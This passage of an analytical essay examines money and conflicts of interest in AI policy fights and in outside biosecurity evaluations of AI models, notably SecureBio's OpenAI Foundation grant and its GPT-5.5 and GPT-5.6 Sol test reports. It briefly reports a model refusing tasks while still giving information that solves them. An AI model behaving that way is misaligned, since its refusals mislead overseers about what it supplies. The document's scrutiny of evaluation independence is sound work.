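Industry opponents of AI regulation became much better funded in 2025. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the press coverage, also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as backers, and reports that the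 network raised $125 million in 2025.

One of the network's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. One committee spent $118,350 against him in a week. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The serious harms listed in the bill include help with biological weapons. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated".

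Brockman's donations also complicate the older charge against Open Philanthropy. In 2023 critics named OpenAI as a likely winner from strict rules, yet two years later its president was helping to pay for a campaign against such rules. He may have expected different rules, or the company's position may have changed. Either way, the leading companies do not all profit from regulation as simply as the critics assumed. Anthropic, on the other side, has given $20 million to Public First, which plans to support candidates who favour AI safeguards and does not have to disclose its donors.

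Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has had its own disclosure problem. Wired reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the nonprofit's message about the threat from China. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the adverts did not reveal who had paid for them. It also called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", although the published donors were co-founders of OpenAI and Palantir, not the companies.

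### How much weight to give an interested speaker

A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, because it makes those claims less informative. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. An independent expert would warn the senator 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from this expert should raise the senator's estimate to 50 percent. Another expert works for a company that profits from alarm and would warn the senator 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 75 percent of the time if it were not. The same warning from this expert should raise the senator's estimate from 20 percent to only about 23 percent.

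The second warning is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, but dismissing it because of the speaker's employer doesn't show whether the model is safe. Dismissing an investor's reassurance because the investor would lose money if Congress required licences doesn't show that either.

A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders have to take the speaker's word than when they can examine the method and repeat the work. Anthropic's 2023 warning about biological misuse depended on tests whose data it did not publish, so its commercial position was a good reason for caution. Meta had an obvious interest in the view that 2023 chatbots offered little beyond a search engine, but RAND's experiment gave that view some support. Anyone who doubts either side can run a new comparison with an internet-only group.

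### The charge in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, the funding charge had grown from a dispute about particular grants, studies and fellows into part of a national fight over whether to regulate AI at all. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He named Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as its backers. Fortune contrasted this explanation with more ordinary reasons for distrust, such as fears about jobs and privacy.

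In 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put forward a much larger total in *The $43 Billion Machine*. It said that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. By its count, political donations accounted for $611 million, of which 99.8 percent went to Democrats, and Coefficient Giving had made $3.9 billion in grants.

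In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, described the whole $6 billion as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes", though by the group's own count only about a tenth of it was political giving. Buzzetti also applied the 99.8 percent figure to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the report's summary applies it to the whole network, including Bankman-Fried and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In the New York Post's account, the $611 million also covered AI safety organisations.

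The figure for Coefficient Giving is not inflated, since the organisation itself claimed more than $4 billion by late 2025. But the $5.9 billion total includes grants with no connection to AI, which made up most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Known awards to the organisations in the biological weapons dispute come to roughly $230 million, or about 4 percent of the total. The report's summary does not mention biological weapons.

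The partisan charge has a little more substance. An Open Philanthropy employee acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The employee said Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors and had trouble finding enough promising ones. Moskovitz is also a major Democratic donor, but Horizon's fellows have worked for both parties in Congress.

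The Bull Moose Project has its own interests. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The same commentary faults the New York Post for quoting the head of Build American AI on the subject without mentioning who funds that group. The Bull Moose Project's arithmetic is wrong regardless of these connections, and comparing its summary with its press release is enough to find the mistakes.

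A newer version of the charge concerns the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's shares. Bass (2026), writing on X in September, identified it as Good Ventures and valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion. He argued that Good Ventures' grantees needed Anthropic to survive, and that warnings about AI would get louder as the company grew richer. The Times confirmed only that the stake would be worth billions. If Good Ventures did receive the shares, its tax filing for 2025 should list them.

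The dependence Bass identified is real, but it would not bias all research in the same direction. A foundation worried about its Anthropic shares might welcome warnings about AI in general but dread a study showing that Anthropic's own model helped people make weapons. Now that Anthropic is a public company, the foundation could also sell its shares, usually after a waiting period, and its grants would then depend much less on Anthropic's success.

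Coefficient Giving does not appear to have answered the Bull Moose Project publicly. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed AI companies in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that September, saying "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Moskovitz told the Times in November that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that all the leading developers should slow down. A slowdown could cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal, so his statement counts somewhat against the charge of private gain, though less than if he had still owned the shares.

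The financial connection may soon grow. Semafor described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to handle much of the money they give away. The technology news site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Biosecurity researchers with Coefficient Giving grants could end up testing models built by their funder's largest donors. That would give them a reason to treat Anthropic leniently, the opposite of the bias critics have alleged since 2023.

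## Biosecurity evaluators paid by AI companies

Some biosecurity researchers test AI models for companies that pay them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that employed two of the 2023 classroom exercise's authors, has an AI division that evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In the second half of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's other division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks. The concern about company funding is that it will make evaluators too lenient, whereas critics of philanthropic funders say their grants make AI look more dangerous than it is.

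### How a company commissions an evaluation

A developer usually brings in outside evaluators shortly before it releases a model. The evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to an early version, often with some safeguards turned off so they can find out what it is capable of. They run their own tests and send the company their findings. The company summarises these in the safety report it publishes with the model, and the evaluators may publish a report of their own.

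AI developers usually pay their outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI also sees the findings first, and contract excerpts it released require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for accuracy and confidential information, but its definition of confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the contract itself. One excerpt appears to let researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. That right is useful, but it comes too late to affect the release, and the public version has its safeguards on.

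SecureBio has published stricter rules for its AI division. It asks companies to cover its costs for some evaluations and takes no money for others, and it promises to disclose in every public report which arrangement applied. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see reports before publication and can point out business secrets, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private so that it can check whether a model has simply learned the others. If OpenAI's usual terms apply to SecureBio, OpenAI could refuse to approve a report that SecureBio wanted to publish. OpenAI treats contract terms as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whose rules would prevail.

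A company that commissions an evaluation wants to release its model on time and persuade customers and officials that the model is safe. An evaluator who hopes for more work, or just for access to the next model, has a reason to soften the wording of unfavorable findings.

Companies may not mind some alarming results. A high score on a biology exam also suggests that a model will be useful to scientists, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) tells evaluators to get the strongest performance they can from the company's models. Bias is more likely in judgments of safeguards, since no company benefits from a report that its safeguards fail. Evaluators can also introduce bias by putting too little effort into testing. OpenAI cites a British government cybersecurity test in which a tenfold increase in the model's working budget improved its performance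 by up to 59 percent. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget could have understated the danger while reporting every result honestly.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

The grant grew out of a conversation in May 2025 between the head of SecureBio's detection division and a member of OpenAI's policy staff. When the head of detection told colleagues about it, they mainly responded that OpenAI might start by not making models that could help people cause pandemics, but the talks continued. The OpenAI employee and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's co-founders, later moved to the OpenAI Foundation, which made the grant. The grant fits the foundation's resilience programme, which Zaremba described in *Resilience in the age of AI* as its next major programme.

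The detection division sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which pathogens to look for. SecureBio plans to use the grant over one year to shorten the time between sample and result from fourteen days to three, and to collect swabs in three more cities. The grant is nearly twice as large as all of SecureBio's known awards from Open Philanthropy combined.

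The foundation is a separate organisation from OpenAI's for-profit company, but their boards are almost identical, and the foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company. If a damaging report cut the company's value by $4 billion, the foundation would lose about $1 billion.

SecureBio says its two divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and that the grant can fund only detection. The money is kept in its own account, and nobody in the detection division reviews AI evaluations before publication. The foundation placed no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say. According to the head of detection, the foundation also wanted this separation and asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

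These measures make it hard for the grant to pay for a lenient evaluation directly, but they don't remove the indirect incentive. The evaluators know that their colleagues in the detection division depend on money from OpenAI's foundation, and harsh verdicts on OpenAI's safeguards might cost that division funding. SecureBio also has an incentive to report alarming results about what models can do, because such results help the detection division raise money. When SecureBio announced the grant, it cited its AI division's finding that leading models outscored every human expert the division had tested as a reason to build an early warning system quickly.

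### The GPT-5.5 evaluation

As evidence that the AI division could resist this pressure, the head of detection cited its evaluation of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026. The grant had been under discussion for months by then, and the division's leaders knew about it. They published a critical report while the grant was still pending.

SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. The later version outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology exam, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found the refusals "relatively robust", because the models recognised high-risk requests and mostly gave only general guidance.

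Some of the automated tests were less reassuring. The model sometimes refused a task, suggested a supposedly safer alternative, and then gave information that would have solved the original task. On one task it refused in every run but still earned points. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

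The published report is milder than the head of detection's description of it, which called the safeguards illusory on these tests. The report's opening summary mentions that changing the wording of a request could weaken refusals, but not that some refusals contained partial answers. The evaluators may have thought their conversations with the model were more typical of how people would use it. Someone who read only the summary would still think the safeguards were better than the full results show.

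A critical report is good evidence against the crudest kind of influence. If the foundation had expected silence in return for its money, the AI division would have had reason to delay publication or omit the worst results. The report, like any single study, is much weaker evidence against subtle influence. The head of detection, who chose this example, also had an interest in defending the grant.

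April may also not have been the hardest test of the AI division's independence, because the grant was still pending. By the time SecureBio asks for more money, its detection division may have staff, laboratory supplies and collection sites that depend on the grant. An evaluation published shortly before the funder decides on that request would be better evidence of whether the AI division is independent.

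The next evaluation is a second example, though it also came before the foundation announced the grant. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90 percent. But its closing summary thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and leaves out the shortfall, and its introduction says that the analysis should help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse". Courtesy to a company that controls access doesn't prove bias. It would be much more troubling if the wording grew warmer over several years while the results stayed the same.

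Researchers could test whether funding affects SecureBio's conclusions by removing developers' names from its reports and asking outside experts to rate how well the conclusions match the results. They could then compare the ratings for companies that fund SecureBio with the ratings for companies that don't. They could also compare evaluators' results for the same model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, for example, includes biological evaluations by both SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

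### Objections to the grant

The head of detection volunteered that companies typically pay SecureBio to evaluate their models, and that OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 evaluation. These payments are a closer tie than the grant because the money goes to the evaluators themselves. Anthropic employees also give money to SecureBio, which evaluates Anthropic's models. The head of detection did not expect anyone to demand a favourable report and was more worried that evaluations would gradually become too generous. The head of detection asked readers to speak up if SecureBio ever seemed unfairly positive about either company, or unfairly negative to compensate, and promised to say so publicly and, if necessary, resign if anyone used the grant to put pressure on the evaluators.

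In an online discussion of the grant, one critic replied that disclosing a bad arrangement does not improve it. The critic thought a multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence, because SecureBio would not have to please OpenAI again so soon. The head of detection answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding and acknowledged this might have been a mistake.

The critic also asked whether SecureBio could have found the money elsewhere. The head of detection said that turning down only OpenAI's money would have delayed the work by about six months. Turning down all money connected to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees and probably grants from Coefficient Giving, would have made fundraising extremely hard. SecureBio would probably have had to greatly shrink the programme or do work it considered less valuable.

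Another objection was that better outbreak detection would give OpenAI an excuse to take more risks with its models. The head of detection considered the grant tiny compared with the commercial pressure on OpenAI to move fast, and asked how refusing it would make the company more careful. This argument is persuasive about OpenAI's research plans but less so about its reputation. The head of detection accepted that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover, and called that the largest concern about taking it, but added that OpenAI could have bought better publicity by paying for museum tickets or rural ambulances.

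When asked whether the evaluators felt free to criticise OpenAI, the head of detection said the evaluators had repeatedly encouraged the detection division to accept the money because they did not expect it to affect their work. The head was by far most worried about access. AI companies decide who may test an unreleased model, for how long and with which safeguards on, so an evaluator who is too negative may not get to test the next one, and returning the $17.2 million would not change that.

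### Evaluators that turn money down

Other evaluators have stricter funding rules. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it discloses that it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, charges companies a market rate. But *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company's models.

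Apollo's rule would have stopped it from taking a grant like SecureBio's if the OpenAI Foundation counts as part of the organisation being evaluated. The foundation arguably should count, because it has almost the same board as the company and its endowment is made up of company shares.

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relied on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit" option. It also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not always mark where it had done so.

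Turning down money can also harm other groups. The head of the AI safety organisation who accused Open Philanthropy of having unspoken limits also reported that METR and the related Alignment Research Center had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to reduce conflicts of interest. By this account, they took much of the field's other funding, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The account is second-hand, and another participant in the same discussion listed METR among Open Philanthropy's grantees.

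OpenAI's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was much smaller than its foundation's grant to SecureBio. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported that NTI was one of 14 organisations chosen from more than 400 applicants to share $1 million. An equal split would give each about $71,000, but the magazine could not establish NTI's share. Each organisation could also get up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. NTI planned to study how AI developers and biosecurity experts could share information about AI-related biological threats across borders, and to use its credits to label and analyse data.

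This project does not involve grading OpenAI's models, so the conflict is weaker than SecureBio's. Some conflict remains because NTI also runs a working group on biological evaluations. NTI forbids participants to disclose confidential information and bases the group's written work on public sources (NTI 2026). These rules should stop companies from using the group to exchange secrets, but companies could still influence which evaluation methods it prefers.

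OpenAI has also bought shares in biosecurity companies. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI was leading a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against the misuse of AI. A shareholder's interest lasts longer than a one-year grant, so a company in this position would need especially strong safeguards if it evaluated OpenAI's models.

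### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it would help most where readers don't know who paid. The 2024 RAND study thanks unnamed "supporters", and it would have been easier to judge if it had listed its donors and how much they gave. SecureBio's rule covers whether it was paid for an evaluation, but it could also cover the amount and what share of its budget that represents. The share is useful because a $50,000 fee matters far more to an organisation with $200,000 than to one with $20 million. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives.

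An evaluator paid from a pooled fund could upset one contributor without losing all its income. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. The Forum says its existing AI Safety Fund, established in late 2023, has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Even with pooled funding, all the companies would prefer reports that make strict regulation look unnecessary, so someone independent of them would have to choose the evaluators.

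Registered designs would address choices that evaluators make after seeing the results. Before testing begins, the evaluator would publish, or give a third party, the list of tests, the effort planned for each, and the result that would count as a failure. SecureBio, for instance, could have set an acceptable refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in advance, and then had to report any shortfall in its summary. This would change current practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the developers' reports it examined specified what evidence would disprove their conclusions about a model's capabilities. Registration would not help if the evaluator chose easy tests, and some details would have to stay private for security.

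Stronger publication rights would prevent a company from suppressing a report. METR sent companies a draft of its risk report a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made minor corrections in response to their comments. OpenAI could adopt the same rule for its contractors, keeping a veto only over trade secrets and dangerous biological information. An outside referee could settle disputes about what falls into those categories. Evaluators might still soften their drafts to stay on good terms with the company.

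With government testing, the government would pay evaluators instead of the AI company. SecureBio (2026) reports that the European Commission has chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI to develop biological threat evaluations for the EU's AI Act, and that SecureBio had already won a similar award from the US government. Public contracts give evaluators another source of income but do not by themselves remove their conflicts of interest, since SecureBio can work for the Commission and OpenAI at the same time. In July 2026, ANSI (2026) described a new programme at the US standards agency NIST that tests models on unseen data and publishes the results, but developers choose whether to submit a model, and the programme does not focus on biology.

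Only a legal duty to give evaluators access would take away the companies' power to choose who tests their models. SecureBio's head of detection favours such a duty, expects official rules on payments, disclosure and recusal to come with it, and doubts that those rules would forbid a grant like the OpenAI Foundation's.
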